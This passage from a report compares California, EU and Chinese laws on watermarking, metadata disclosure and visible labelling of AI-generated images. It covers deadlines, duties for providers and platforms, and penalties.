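| California | Sites that offer models for download | Don't knowingly offer generators that leave out the disclosure | 1 January 2027 |
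| California | Makers of cameras and recorders | Hidden disclosure by default on new devices | 1 January 2028 |
| EU | Providers of generators | Machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older systems |
| EU | Organisations that use generators | Tell people about deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| China | Generators and platforms | Visible labels and metadata; checks on uploads | 1 September 2025 |

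#### California

On 30 September 2026, SB 1000 amended California's AI Transparency Act, which had applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users, and removed that threshold. Under the text reproduced by CalMatters (2026), the Act's hidden disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time, and a unique number for the picture, and state whether the system created or altered it. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible.

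Metadata can hold all those details but is easy to remove, while a watermark lasts longer but can store little data. The law allows providers to link to a permanent web page containing the details instead, so a provider could store only an identifier in the watermark.

SB 1000 also dropped a requirement that providers offer users a visible label. Its author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels imply everything without one is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). The same problem affects hidden marks once a platform displays them, so platforms will need careful wording for pictures without provenance data.

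If a provider learns that a licensee has changed its generator so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the generator or stop using it, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The standard penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. One continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year, which a large company could easily afford.

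The 2027 duties come from an earlier amendment, set out in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). The rule for download sites could matter most for open models. Model weights alone usually add no metadata, because the software around them adds it, so the sites will have to decide what counts as a generator that places the disclosure. A mark trained into the decoder would fit the rule better, though a determined user could remove it.

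Early compliance was patchy. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined thirteen companies in August and concluded that their tools needed improvement. Compliance Week reported that several platforms still had no tool.

#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) sets out. Organisations that publish deepfakes must also disclose them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but nobody has to label material published before the rules applied, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

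The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June to help companies comply, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. OpenAI and several other large developers have signed it. Publishers that sign commit to having suitable policies for human review or editorial control and a named person or company responsible for what they publish, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

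#### China

China's Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued labelling rules in March 2025. The rules took effect that September, along with a mandatory national standard. Generators that could mislead the public must visibly label their pictures and videos. The height of the lettering on a picture must be at least 5% of the length of its shorter side, or about 51 pixels on a 1024 by 1024 image. Providers must also record the file's origin in its metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

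Platforms have to check uploads and label them according to the evidence. They label a file as AI-generated if its metadata identifies it as such, as possibly generated if only the uploader has declared it, and as suspected if the platform has only found traces of generation. These labels give viewers some idea of the uncertainty, but the third depends on detectors that mistake some real photographs for generated ones.

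If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider must explain the user's duty to label it before supplying it, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The rules also forbid people from removing, altering or forging labels. California's Act has no general ban on removing marks, because legislators dropped a proposed ban on tools made mainly for that purpose before they passed AB 853.
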